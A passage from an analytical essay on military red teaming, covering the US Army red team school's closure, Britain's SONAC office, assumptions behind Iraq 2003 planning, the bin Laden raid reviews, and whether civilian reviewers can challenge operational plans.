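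The blogger logos52, in *On Red Team's Closure*, also went through the school and credits it with making them a better analyst, but calls the closure "100% justified". logos52 argues that many of the tools took too much time and assumed that busy leaders could behave like a permanent think tank, and that leaders put off decisions because they worried about unforeseen events. If the only choice were to keep the school or close it, logos52 would have closed it. If other options were available, logos52 would have kept about 20 percent of it, mainly the critical thinking, and replaced long checklists and workshops with quick drills.

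The complaint about hesitation is plausible, since premortems lowered people's confidence in several experiments. But logos52 gives no example of a decision that came too late, and neither Bucci nor Hoffman gives an example of a decision that the school's training improved. All three think the basic ideas are valuable and disagree mainly about whether a separate school was worth its cost.

Garri Hendell gives a more practical explanation in The Forge, an Australian defence department website. An American unit at home spends most of its time recruiting, training and proving that it is ready to deploy. These tasks have clear goals, so commanders had little use for people whose job was to question how they had defined the problem. Hendell also thinks that enlarging the Army is intellectually easier, and more popular in Congress, than studying how an enemy thinks.

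None of these explanations depends on whether red teams improved plans. The Army could have closed a useful school because its courses were associated with counterinsurgency, or kept a useless one because its graduates had influential friends. We also can't infer from the closure which parts of the curriculum worked, because the Army stopped funding all of it at once, including the lessons on premortems, world religions and personal reflection.

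### Red team posts and doctrine since the closure

Red team posts outlasted the school. *Maximize Your Returns* reports that on 5 September 2024 an Army database listed 235 of them across the active Army, the National Guard and the Army Reserve. This figure counts posts coded for a certified red team member, so it does not show how many were filled, or how many of the people in them had taken the course. Oren, who has managed personnel requirements for the Army Reserve, thinks there were too few trained people to have a credible effect on plans and orders.

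Hendell reports that the Army formally removed the designated red team posts from its divisions in September 2025. The 2024 total is probably too high now. Hendell thinks red teaming may survive informally in some units, and hopes the Army's current enthusiasm for innovation will give people another way to question accepted ideas. But innovation programmes have mostly looked for new equipment, and staff officers who want better equipment may not want to hear that a plan rests on a bad assumption.

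Oren also compares how often the services' manuals mention red teams:

| Service | Manual | Mentions of red teams |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Field Manual 5-0, on planning and orders | 10, in more than 400 pages |
| Marine Corps | Warfighting Publication 5-10, on planning | 61, including an appendix |
| Air Force | Doctrine Publication 3-0, on operations | Two paragraphs |

Oren gives no count for the Navy. The comparison is rough because the Air Force entry comes from its operations manual instead of its newer planning manual, and because the two paragraphs describe red teams that play the enemy. Such mentions don't show whether a service wants people to challenge its plans. The Army's ten mentions include an instruction to use red teams in wargames during planning, so the Army still tells staffs to use red teams even though it closed the school that trained people for them.

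*Intel Owns Red*, an article from the American maritime security centre CIMSEC, mentions a Marine Corps red team that worked for the commandant and a current Air Force red team, and says the Navy has lagged behind. The Navy has since begun to develop the Navy Red Enterprise. Because naval intelligence leads it, it may be more useful for understanding opponents than for checking the Navy's own reasoning.

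In August 2026 the US Army War College published Oren's call for the Army to restore formal red team training and place trained people in divisions, brigades and battalions. Oren argues that this would be cheap because the Army could add the qualification to existing posts in planning and operations. That would spread the skills widely, but the same officers would then both write plans and challenge them. Oren's examples include the Allied deception before the Normandy landings in 1944 and the American invasion of Panama in 1989. Both predate the school, so even if red teaming contributed to them, they are weak evidence that the Army needs the school back.

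### The British Defence Secretary's challenge office

In the UK, the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge (SONAC) combines two functions. Net assessment, which began in the United States, is the long-term comparison of a country's strengths and weaknesses with those of its rivals. Challenge means testing the ministry's own policies and assumptions, as the Chilcot Report had urged.

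The Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge (SONAC) developed in stages, so accounts of its founding differ. *Dr Rob Johnson appointed Director of SONAC*, from CCW, an Oxford research centre on war, dates an experimental net assessment unit to 2018. Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, added the challenge function in December 2020. In an early answer to Parliament, the Ministry of Defence listed the new office's tasks as strategic analysis, net assessment, the development of doctrine and red teaming. Policy Exchange, a think tank that had argued for such a unit since 2018, reported the office's establishment in January 2022 in *The MoD's newly independent 'net assessment' capability can make a huge difference* (2022). In May 2022 the Ministry of Defence's *Announcement of new Director appointed to the Secretary of State's Office* named Rob Johnson, an Oxford historian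 and former soldier, as director.

About 25 people worked in the office at first, with help from outside experts and Defence Intelligence. It also took in an older directorate that assessed British combat power for ministers. By November 2023, according to Modern Civil Service, the office had run almost 40 formal red team exercises in two and a half years, and dozens of informal ones. Some were rapid reviews to support decisions about Ukraine. Staff elsewhere in defence could also send the office "challenge papers" that questioned current thinking.

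This is a lot of work for a small team, but the total does not show how many exercises changed a decision. Modern Civil Service acknowledges that challenge is not always successful. It also describes red teaming and wargaming together as structured simulations, so some of the 40 exercises may have involved playing an opponent. The office mostly reviewed policies and strategies rather than operational plans.

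Johnson explained the office's approach to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee in October 2022 (*Defence concepts and capabilities*, 2022). The office's staff compared countries' political and social cohesion, economies, resilience and scientific strength as well as their armed forces. Civilians may know more about several of these subjects than military planners do. Johnson stressed the need to keep questioning assumptions, but also said that the government's 2021 review of security and defence policy had been broadly correct.

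Johnson was much more critical after he left. In evidence for the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The UK contribution to European security* (2025), he said that Britain had too few ships, aircraft and troops for the leading role it claimed in NATO. British planners had assumed that in a serious crisis the rest of the alliance would provide what Britain lacked. He had recently met officials from several other European countries and found that they were all assuming the same of one another.

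This load-bearing assumption may look reasonable in each country's plan, but it fails when someone reads the plans together. A lay reviewer could find it by asking each government which forces it expects to borrow and from whom, but working out how many ships the alliance needs would take an expert.

Johnson's two sessions were two and a half years apart and dealt with different questions, so the contrast between them doesn't necessarily mean he held back while in office. A country can identify its threats correctly and still not have enough ships to meet them. We also can't tell from his public evidence in 2022 what he was telling ministers in private.

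In July 2025 the Ministry of Defence (2025) told Parliament that it had no plans to abolish the office, which then had about thirty staff and would continue to run red teams and wargames. It also said that Malcolm Chalmers, who according to RUSI had spent 17 years at that defence think tank, would become the Defence Secretary's strategic adviser and head of review and challenge. He would oversee the office and set its tasks but would not manage its staff. In a second answer the same day, the ministry said that Chalmers would not directly replace the director but would have many of the same responsibilities, and that a civil servant would run the office day to day.

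John Healey, the Defence Secretary who appointed Chalmers, has since left the post. Dan Jarvis succeeded him in June 2026 (Harding, 2026, *Keir Starmer names new defence secretary after shock rebellion*). *Can Wes Streeting Deliver for UK Defence?* (Dods Political Intelligence) dates Wes Streeting's appointment to 20 July 2026. The ministry's 2025 assurance therefore predates Streeting and may not describe what he wants from the office.

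In *Give Process a Chance*, Lester (2026), a retired air vice-marshal, calls the office's creation a useful attempt to strengthen strategic thinking in defence. But he says it could not by itself fix a ministry in which responsibility was fragmented and finance had too much influence over strategy. When it opened, the government was politically weak and had little time left for wider change. Lester was writing in support of the reforms that followed, so he had a reason to stress what earlier efforts left undone. But if he is right, the office could have given excellent advice with little visible result.

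### Independence, access and a willing leader

The American teams worked inside the headquarters whose plans they reviewed, while the British office answered to a minister above the military staffs. The American arrangement gave reviewers daily contact with planners, but commanders could come to treat the reviewers as extra planning staff. Armed Forces Journal's *Don't box in the red team* warns that such a team has less to add as ordinary planners learn the same techniques, even though groupthink and standard procedures still cause problems. It argues that red teams should also review their own organization independently.

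Policy Exchange thought direct access to the Defence Secretary would let the British office speak honestly about major decisions. This access protects reviewers from the staffs they criticize but makes them dependent on one politician. Five people, including Wallace, have been Defence Secretary since he added the challenge function. The 2025 arrangement may also have made the office's access less direct, since the ministry described the office's work as an input to Chalmers's advice. Chalmers might get the office a better hearing than it could alone, or he might pass on only the findings he agrees with.

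Reviewers also need to see the material behind a plan. The American teams could question its authors while they were still writing, and the British office could use secret intelligence. A civilian who receives only the finished document can do neither. To review an AI-written plan, a civilian would need at least the planning packet and the name of an officer who has to answer questions about it.

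In *Risking critique*, a 2007 article in Armed Forces Journal, Colonel Alan Batschelet describes how the leaders of the 4th Infantry Division asked for a red team less than two months after returning from Iraq. Almost all of them had served at least one combat tour there, and their commander had travelled more than 50,000 miles through the streets of Baghdad. Although they knew the city well, they wanted three officers to question their decisions. Leaders like these would probably have listened to a good objection from anyone, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how a red team would fare under a commander who had not asked for one.

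Even a leader who listens may not act. Johnson told the Commons committee that Britain had drawn many lessons from the war in Ukraine without putting them into practice. He also recalled that a senior civil servant, on hearing that the 2023 defence review needed to be radical, replied that it would be radical to implement a defence review for a change.

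## Case reports: plans that were challenged and plans that were not

The 2003 Iraq war was one of the British government's main reasons for wanting its decisions challenged more, and official documents show the planners' beliefs in unusual detail. American and British forces defeated the Iraqi army within weeks. The worst failures came after the fighting, in the period American planners called Phase IV, and several stemmed from written assumptions.

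### What planners assumed about Iraq after the fighting

During 2002, staff at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, prepared slides on the invasion for President George W. Bush, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and senior commanders. Battle and Blanton (2007), in *TOP SECRET POLO STEP*, published the slides after their research group, the National Security Archive, obtained them under freedom of information law. A slide from August 2002 lists "key planning assumptions", including these:

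- The State Department would promote the creation of a broad, credible provisional government before the invasion.
- Iraqi troops would stay in their garrisons and not fight American forces.
- The Iraqi regime had some capability in weapons of mass destruction.

According to Gulf News' *US planned 2006 Iraq exit*, another slide shows the American ground force was expected to fall steadily from 270,000 to 5,000 within 45 months of the invasion, by December 2006.

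No provisional government existed when the invasion began. Some Iraqi units fought, most soldiers went home, and the occupation authorities dissolved the army in May 2003. Searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons. In December 2006 well over 100,000 American troops were still in Iraq, fighting an insurgency.

The planners chose troop numbers that made sense only if nobody organized serious armed resistance, but they did not list this as an assumption. In RAND's terms it was an implicit assumption, and a reader could have inferred it from the chart of troop numbers. The National Security Archive (2013) later described the plans as "assuming out of existence any possible insurgency".

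The Chilcot Report (Iraq Inquiry, 2016) describes other assumptions behind British planning. In February 2003 officials told Tony Blair, the prime minister, that a new administration could rely on a "relatively competent Iraqi civil service". They expected it to keep working, as it had through several changes of regime. Blair told the inquiry that this assumption proved wrong and that Britain had no plan for that possibility.

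The Ministry of Defence also expected to keep a force of 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers in the field for no more than about six months. Lord Boyce, then head of the armed forces, told the inquiry that he had never thought British troops were very likely to be out of Iraq by then. The inquiry concluded that nobody had fully considered how the deployment would affect Britain's ability to continue operations after the fighting.

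A third assumption was that the United Nations would give the occupying countries a mandate to rebuild Iraq. On 6 March 2003, two weeks before the invasion, Blair chaired the first meeting of ministers devoted to the aftermath. He told officials to continue planning on that assumption, although nobody could guarantee a mandate.

The last assumption can be seen only by comparing several organizations' plans. The headquarters that ran British operations overseas had planned to rely on American arrangements for humanitarian aid, and assumed that Britain's Department for International Development would be responsible for aid in the British area. But the Americans were relying on international organizations and charities, which were unlikely to be there in the first weeks, and the department intended to support UN agencies wherever in Iraq the need was greatest. The headquarters reported the gap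 on 5 March. It estimated that aid in the British area would cost £60 million to £100 million over two months. The department expected to have only £60 million to £65 million for all of Iraq.

### Who questioned the assumptions

Military officers raised some of the earliest doubts. General Anthony Zinni, a former head of Central Command, had seen gaps in the older invasion plan, particularly in how it dealt with order after the war, and held a wargame called Desert Crossing in 1999 to examine them. Battle and Blanton write that the game assumed 400,000 troops and the result was "still a mess". Rumsfeld pressed Zinni's successor, General Tommy Franks, to use a smaller force, and by December 2001 Franks had reduced the plan to 275,000 troops.

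Secretary of State Colin Powell told Bush in August 2002 that he would become "the proud owner of 25 million people", and later called Franks with concerns about troop numbers. The State Department was also involved in a separate project on Iraq after Saddam Hussein, which had begun in October 2001, according to the National Security Archive.

According to one of their slides, the war planners worked in "a very small group", and they described themselves as thinking outside the box but "inside a compartment". This secrecy limited the number of people who could object. Presenting the plan on slides also made objections harder, because a slide can list an assumption and a troop number without explaining how one leads to the other, which leaves a reviewer less reasoning to check. Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the ground invasion, complained that he received slides where he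 would once have received a plan or an order. He did challenge one part of the plan in December 2002, when he argued for a larger invading force, and by the end of the month Rumsfeld had essentially agreed.

In Britain the most direct challenge came from Clare Short, a politician with no military background who ran the Department for International Development. She wrote to Blair on 5 March that rebuilding Iraq without a UN mandate would breach international law. She also warned that the new American office for reconstruction was "under-staffed, under-resourced and under-prepared". Her officials had already told her that the office's plans for civil administration were the least advanced and that it had not started on telecommunications.

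The Ministry of Defence set up a red team in its intelligence staff in late February. The team consulted regional experts assembled by King's College London and, for one paper, Iraqi exiles. In its first report, on 28 February, the team warned that coalition forces had to take immediate responsibility for law and order or other groups would fill the gap. It predicted that most Iraqis would at first see the coalition as liberators, but that support would quickly fade without an acceptable interim government and a clear path to Iraqi rule. It also warned that al-Qaida might deliberately cause civilian casualties.

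These were good warnings, though the team drew heavily on earlier British intelligence assessments. They came 20 days before the invasion. Three of the team's five reports appeared after it began, including "What Will Happen in Baghdad?", issued on 7 April, two days before the city fell.

The team sent its papers to the chiefs of staff, the Foreign Office and the head of the Joint Intelligence Committee, but the Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that anyone in the prime minister's office saw them and could not establish how anyone used them. Martin Howard, a senior defence intelligence official, told the inquiry that the team had raised "some interesting points" but that he did not recall it having a huge impact. He thought any practical effect would have been on analysts and not necessarily on policy. Lawrence Freedman, one of the experts who contributed to the first paper, later sat on the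 inquiry, which may have made its members more attentive to the team's work.

### What a reader without operational expertise could have marked

Most of these assumptions were fairly easy to recognize as load-bearing. Even a reader who had never commanded troops could see that a country without a government, a civil service or an army would need more foreign troops for longer. The table shows how a reader could have tested whether the assumptions were also vulnerable.

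| Assumption | What a lay reader could have asked | What took expertise |
|---|---|---|
| A provisional government would exist before the invasion | Who will be in it, and where will it meet while Saddam Hussein is in power? | Knowledge of Iraqi politics |
| Iraqi troops would stay in their garrisons | Who will feed, pay and guard them afterwards? | Judging whether they would fight |
| 5,000 American troops would be enough by December 2006 | Who will keep order as the others leave? | Estimating how many troops that would take |
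| The civil service would keep working | When did it last survive a change of regime? | Knowledge of how Iraqi ministries worked |
| The UN would provide a mandate | What may our forces legally do without one? | International law and diplomacy |
| Britain's large force would be needed for six months at most | What happens in the seventh month? | Knowing how soon other brigades could take over |

The question about the civil service is the best example, because checking it required only a date. The Ba'ath party had ruled Iraq since 1968, so the last change of regime was 35 years in the past. The inquiry notes in a footnote that it is unclear which changes the officials had in mind. Because the officials were appealing to past experience, a reviewer following the British assumptions review would have had good reason to question this sentence.

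Blair's evidence suggests why nobody questioned the assumption of a working civil service. He said that with "even more focus" on planning, officials would still have made that assumption and concentrated on humanitarian problems. He may be right about more planning of the same kind, but someone reviewing a plan's assumptions has to ask what would happen if civil servants did not come to work.

Two parts of the plan also contradicted each other. In a passage that Battle and Blanton quote, Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor point out that American leaders expected to find hundreds of sites connected with banned weapons, but sent far too few troops to secure them or to close Iraq's borders. If the weapons had existed, the invasion might have allowed terrorists to get them. A careful civilian could have asked who would guard the sites, but it would have taken operational expertise to work out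 how many soldiers each site needed and to recognize that an answer such as "the units already in the area" was inadequate.

The lay reader in the table knows how the war turned out. But before the invasion, Short and her officials asked two questions of this kind, about the mandate and about who would run the country, and red team members and their outside experts raised related ones. In Britain, at least, late warnings and ministers' delays in deciding how to respond were a greater difficulty than finding the weak assumptions. At the meeting on 6 March, officials asked ministers to decide urgently whether Britain should take charge of a region of Iraq. They did not decide, though Blair asked for the first time for a single British plan for the aftermath.

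### The reviews before the bin Laden raid

In the spring of 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send troops to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden was living. The agency had followed one of bin Laden's former couriers to the compound, but nobody had seen bin Laden there. The compound had no telephone or internet connection, its residents burned their rubbish, and one family never left.

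Several groups reviewed the evidence, and accounts differ about who they were and what they concluded. Michael Morell, then the CIA's deputy director, describes two red teams in CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid*. The first consisted of the analysts already working on the case, who asked themselves who else could be living in the compound, such as a drug dealer. Kompas (2011) reports that they found five or six alternatives but always thought bin Laden was the best explanation. The head of the agency's counterterrorism centre then asked four trusted analysts from outside it to examine the same intelligence. They also thought bin Laden was there, but were less confident.

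Admiral William McRaven, who planned the raid, remembers another review. In CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* (2021), he says Obama asked Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, to red team the CIA's intelligence, and that Leiter put the chance "anywhere between 60% and 40%". The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer Obama Took Big Risk* (2011), also mentions several estimates of 60 to 80 percent. However, in KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman attributes the lowest figure, 30 or 40 percent, to a deliberately sceptical CIA red team.

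This may be impossible to settle now. Officials put almost nothing on paper to protect the secret, and McRaven and a White House colleague acknowledge that they may misremember some details.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, examined how a president could use such numbers. At one meeting, the leader of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95 percent, most people said about 80, Morell said 60, and the lowest estimates were 40 or even 30. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about even.

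Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that he should have combined the estimates. If 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent are equally credible, the best single figure is their average:

(40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 ≈ 69 percent

If some estimates are more credible, they should count for more. Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount the red team's figure because its members were told to interpret the evidence sceptically. Leaving it out raises the average to 78 percent. They also note that the team leader's estimate of 95 percent may have been too high because the leader was so close to the case. Leaving out both figures gives an average of 70 percent.

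Whether to discount the red team's estimate depends on what its members were told to do. If they had to argue against the CIA's conclusion, their estimate was not what they believed, and the president should not have averaged it with the others. But Morell says the four outside analysts examined the intelligence and said what they thought. If so, discounting their estimate because they were called a "red team" would waste the review. Reviewers who give a probability should therefore state whether they believe it or chose it to make the best case for the other side.

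Averaging also works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's example, two analysts both start with a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and raises the estimate to 30 percent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40 percent. If they shared what they knew, both estimates would probably rise further, so an average of 35 percent is too low. The advisers in 2011 had mostly seen the same intelligence, so this was probably not a serious problem for Obama.

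Friedman and Zeckhauser also recommend telling a leader how much an estimate is likely to change with more time and information. Knowing this was probably more useful to Obama than the exact percentage. He had little to gain by waiting. The CIA's director had told the White House that the agency was close to the limit of what it could learn soon, and McRaven thought that after early May the summer heat, which reduces a helicopter's lift, would force a delay of about four months. The uncertainty was also a reason to prefer a raid to a missile strike. The 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers* explains that a strike might have killed everyone inside without establishing whether bin Laden was one of them.

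McRaven says the probability did not affect the raid's tactics, since his force would have approached and searched the house the same way whoever lived there. The assumption was load-bearing for the decision to launch the raid, but not for its tactics. When McRaven heard the 40 percent figure, he expected Obama to call off the mission, but Obama approved it.

The president also challenged an assumption in the plan itself. McRaven had thought that if Pakistani troops surrounded his men, having bin Laden might let them negotiate their way out. Obama did not want to depend on Pakistan's goodwill and told McRaven to have his men ready to fight their way out. A civilian thus questioned the assumption, and a military planner worked out the remedy. The White House colleague remembers this as a fundamental change, but McRaven says he already had a force prepared to get the men out, so the plan may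 have changed less than the colleague remembers. Unlike most lay reviewers, Obama could also give orders.

### Premortems without a written record

*Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) describes how officials in Washington used premortems on defence strategies and concepts. From 2002 to 2007, Jim Miller led a red team of outsiders that reviewed concepts for the Defense Secretary's office and the Joint Staff. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, had introduced him to the premortem.

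Miller and Rosenblum considered how a premortem could itself go wrong, and found three dangers:

- Opponents inside the government could use the results as ammunition, telling the secretary that reviewers had found a dozen major problems in an hour.
- The results, or just the fact that officials had held a premortem, could leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for the strategy.
- Participants could use the exercise to water the strategy down or delay it in a futile attempt to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum warn that a plan with very little risk may also achieve very little.

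They therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. This is a reasonable way to get people to speak freely. A list of reasons a strategy might fail looks damning to anyone who doesn't know that every strategy has them.

Nobody can check the results of Miller and Rosenblum's premortems. They say that they learned something from every one, but not what it was, whether the sponsors changed anything, or whether any of the imagined failures later happened. People who spend an hour thinking about a strategy will nearly always learn something, so learning something is a low standard. An unwelcome finding is also easier for a sponsor to ignore if no one wrote it down.

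The first two dangers come from other people reading the list too soon. A group could reduce them by sealing its list until the operation is over, or by giving the planners only the changes it recommends. Either way, someone could later compare the warnings with events. The British red team's papers show that people may not act on written warnings, but without those papers the inquiry could not have known about the warnings.

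### The Savannah River premortems

The best numerical record of premortems in use comes from Savannah River, a US government nuclear site in South Carolina. Contractors there tried the technique soon after Klein's 2007 article, then made it routine on their projects. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) covers almost eight years of results.

Participants in 39 premortems identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, with a range of 11 to 60. A session took about three hours, including time to decide how to deal with each risk. Project teams later added risks by reviewing the design, construction, testing and other stages one by one. Premortems had identified 313, or 74 percent, of the 425 risks in the projects' official registers.

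EFCOG's figures do not establish its conclusion that the premortem finds risks far more efficiently than other techniques, because the premortem always came first. If each kind of review, used alone, would have found the same 300 risks, the premortem would get credit for all 300 and the later review would appear to have found nothing. The contractors could have compared the two methods fairly by assigning each to a separate team on the same project, with neither team seeing the other's list.

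The contractors also graded the risks by seriousness. EFCOG gives the same breakdown for both the premortems and the later reviews: 6 percent "force majeure", 13 percent high, 41 percent moderate and 40 percent low. It takes this as evidence that the two methods are equally good at finding serious risks. An exact match in all four categories would be a surprising coincidence, so EFCOG may have printed one chart twice.

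EFCOG did not record how many of the risks came true, which serious problems nobody had predicted, or whether projects with a premortem finished closer to their budgets. The contractors recommend inviting a "wild card", someone from outside the project with broad experience, but they did not record who proposed each risk, so they could not compare the risks that outsiders raised with those that engineers raised.

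### Hindsight and selection

After a plan fails, people look for whoever predicted the failure. In *How the UK messed up Iraq*, the journalist Isabel Hardman reports that the inquiry rejected the claim that nobody could have foreseen the aftermath. The inquiry had good evidence, since the red team's papers and Short's letter are dated. Claims that people make later are weaker. In *Chilcot Tells Us What We Already Knew*, Oxford Research Group says it had been clear about the danger of internal strife and al-Qaida activity. That may well be true, but a reader would need to see what the group published before the invasion, including any predictions that turned out wrong.

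A dated warning proves that someone gave it, but not that officials should have picked it out from the others at the time. Howard described British defence intelligence as producing "a mass of material" about Iraq. Some warnings sounded just as urgent but described problems that never occurred. Short's department wanted the armed forces to prepare for the effects of chemical or biological weapons on civilians, but Iraq had no such weapons to use. Her officials and the military spent much of their last weeks before the invasion arguing about who would handle a humanitarian disaster that did not happen. These concerns were sensible in March 2003, but a minister who acted on all of them would have had less time and money for the problems that did occur.

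Long lists of risks make hindsight less reliable. If every premortem produces about 32 risks, there is a good chance that one of them will resemble whatever goes wrong with the project. The team can then say it foresaw the problem, even if nobody treated that risk as more important than the other 31.

People choose successes in a similar way. The reviews before the bin Laden raid became well known because he was in the house, and most of what we know about them comes from people who took part. If the house had belonged to a drug dealer, the same reviews might now be an example of officials talking themselves into a mistake. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, seems to have understood this. Morell recalls Brennan telling colleagues shortly before the raid that it would not be an intelligence failure if bin Laden was not there.

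Cases like these can show how a warning reaches a decision-maker or fails to. To find out how often the techniques work, someone would have to choose a group of plans before knowing how they turned out, record every warning, and later count how many came true, how many did not, and how many failures nobody had warned about. The contractors at Savannah River already had lists of risks for dozens of projects, so they only had to compare those lists with what happened.

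## How much military knowledge a reviewer needs

Clare Short had no military background, but she gave some of the clearest warnings about post-war Iraq. Some people conclude from cases like hers that an intelligent outsider can use red teaming techniques on almost any plan. Others reply that outsiders can always find objections but cannot tell which ones matter.

### The case for outsiders

Supporters of lay review point out that many of the faults red teams look for are not specifically military. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, names three sources of failure. Planners may be biased, for example by expecting an adversary to behave as they would. They may have blind spots about allies, civilians or supply because those subjects belong to another part of the organization. They may also rely on assumptions supported by weak arguments or weak evidence.

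Gerber served on the red team at US Central Command in 2012 and 2013. The command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power after the NATO-led mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team challenged both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024.

A specialist on Syria with no military training could have questioned the assumption about Assad. The Afghan assumption depended on a political question, whether soldiers would fight for their government, and an operational one, whether they could fight without American aircraft and maintenance crews. Gerber chose both examples knowing how events turned out, and lists no challenges that proved mistaken.

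An outsider may also notice things that everyone in a headquarters takes for granted, because officers who have attended the same schools and read the same manuals tend to regard the same questions as settled. For this sort of reason, RAND's researchers preferred to have outsiders imagine how an assumption might fail. The techniques also do not take long to learn. Gerber suggests that new planners could get their first training in a two-hour module, although they would already know something about military operations.

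### The case for expertise

An objection may take a reviewer a minute to write and the staff a day to answer. Suppose a lay reviewer raises 40 objections, two of them serious, and the staff has time to investigate five. If the staff picks five at random because nobody can rank them, it has about a 24 percent chance of picking at least one serious objection. An expert who could discard half the list while keeping both serious objections would raise that chance to about 45 percent, and one who could put those two at the top would raise it to 100 percent.

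A reviewer can't rank objections without knowing what forces can do. The evacuation plan from earlier sections might use five helicopters to carry 1,200 people from the embassy to a ship. If each helicopter takes 24 passengers and needs two hours for a round trip, the evacuation takes 20 hours. A lay reviewer can check this arithmetic. But helicopters lift less in hot weather, and if each one can take only 16 passengers, the evacuation takes 30 hours. A pilot would see this problem at once, but a lay reviewer might never ask about the temperature and might focus on a lesser problem, such as the ship having only one doctor.

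Inexperienced reviewers can also be alarmed by risks that professionals accept for good reasons. A single supply road looks like a serious weakness, but it may not matter if the force carries enough fuel and food for the whole operation. The RAND developers of assumption-based planning thought that finding implicit assumptions usually took detailed knowledge of the organization, so expertise may affect which objections reviewers list as well as how they rank them.

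The two views are partly compatible, because one is mostly about finding weaknesses and the other about ranking them. They differ on how many of a plan's serious faults an outsider could find. Nobody seems to have counted, across a fair sample of plans, how many failures came from political or logical errors and how many from errors about what forces could do. How many faults an outsider can find probably also depends on whether reviewers can question the staff, since a reviewer who can ask "Under what conditions can a helicopter carry 24 people?" does not need to know the answer beforehand.

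### Should civilians question operational plans at all?

Political scientists have long debated whether civilians should involve themselves in operational planning. Most of this debate is about presidents and ministers, who can give orders, but its arguments also apply to reviewers who can only ask questions.

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington argued that civilian leaders should decide when and for what purposes to use force, and that officers should plan and carry out the operations. Classics of Strategy's *Civil-Military Relations* explains that Huntington saw this as a bargain in which civilians respect the officers' independence in military matters and a professional officer corps serves any legitimate government. He called the arrangement "objective control" and thought it would make the armed forces both more obedient and more effective. In his view, civilians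 who interfere in planning risk producing a bad plan and also weaken the professionalism that keeps officers out of politics.

Eliot Cohen disputed this in *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion as wartime leaders. Following Clausewitz, he argued that politics can affect any military decision, however small. For example, Churchill had to consider whether Atlantic convoys should sail two knots faster. This would protect the ships that could keep up but put the slower ones in more danger, and Britain's survival depended on the cargoes. Cohen also thought civilians had questioned the wrong things in the Vietnam War. President Lyndon Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, helped select bombing targets but never challenged the assumptions behind the Army's search-and-destroy operations.

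Cohen called his alternative an "unequal dialogue", in which civilians and officers argue bluntly and the civilian has the last word. But he accepted that politicians are almost always foolish to try to dictate military action. His four leaders also weren't laypeople in the sense used here. According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, they tried to master the details of war so they could ask officers hard questions. Cohen's argument therefore supports a civilian's right to question any part of a plan, but gives little reason to expect good questions from a civilian who hasn't studied war.

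Cohen chose four leaders he considered great, but civilians can also question a military assumption and be wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq, a hostile article about Cohen's book in The Globalist cited Pentagon sources who said Donald Rumsfeld and his senior civilian colleagues were using the book's arguments to discredit officers opposed to unusually bold plans. If those sources were right, Rumsfeld was doing roughly what Cohen recommended. He questioned the Army's estimate that it needed a very large force, and that estimate turned out to be closer to what the occupation required.

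Huntington's view still strongly influences American officers. Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, argues that it can leave them poorly prepared to give strategic advice, because Huntington wanted officers to keep politics out of their analysis. In the 2009 review of strategy in Afghanistan, senior officers pressed for a large counterinsurgency campaign and seemed to underplay the political obstacles to it. General Stanley McChrystal, who had commanded the international force there, said ten years later that the war was the civilian leaders' responsibility and that he, as a "technician", had needed more troops to achieve his operational objectives. Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) goes further, linking Huntington's influence to American failures in long counterinsurgencies.

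If Brooks is right, plans by officers trained in this tradition should be weakest in their political assumptions, the ones a diplomat or regional specialist can best judge. Huntington's division of labour leaves political aims to civilians, so even a strict follower of his could let a lay reviewer question a plan's political premises. The disagreement is over whether a lay reviewer should question the rest of the plan.

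An auditor who has no authority over the staff and writes no rival plan also threatens military independence less than a minister does. But the risk returns if the auditor reports to someone powerful, because officers may treat a question from the defence secretary's adviser as an instruction.

### RAND's workshops on counterterrorism

In *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, a 2008 RAND study, Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues, including Dewar, addressed part of this problem. They observed that both expert decision-makers and lay citizens often have trouble comparing such strategies because the subject is emotional and the uncertainty is deep. They used two sets of workshops to explore whether assumption-based planning could help groups with sharply different opinions debate the alternatives more systematically.

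The method might help if, for example, one participant wants more strikes on terrorist leaders and another wants fewer. Without it, they could argue for hours about which strategy is tougher or more humane. If each has to name a load-bearing assumption, they may find that one believes a group falls apart without its leader, while the other believes strikes gain the group more members than they kill. They still disagree, but about claims they can check against what happened to earlier groups, without knowing how to plan a strike.

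The RAND researchers were trying to improve a debate rather than find the faults in one plan. They also chose a national strategy, the kind of plan for which Dewar and colleagues thought the method most useful. Even a successful workshop would not show that its participants could find a mistake in an evacuation timetable. To test that, researchers would have to give lay and expert groups the same operational plan and compare the assumptions each group found.

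### What forecasting experiments show

Forecasting is the best-studied task in which informed amateurs compete with professionals on questions about world politics. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as elections and military clashes. The most accurate volunteers became known as superforecasters. Many people have repeated the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30 percent.

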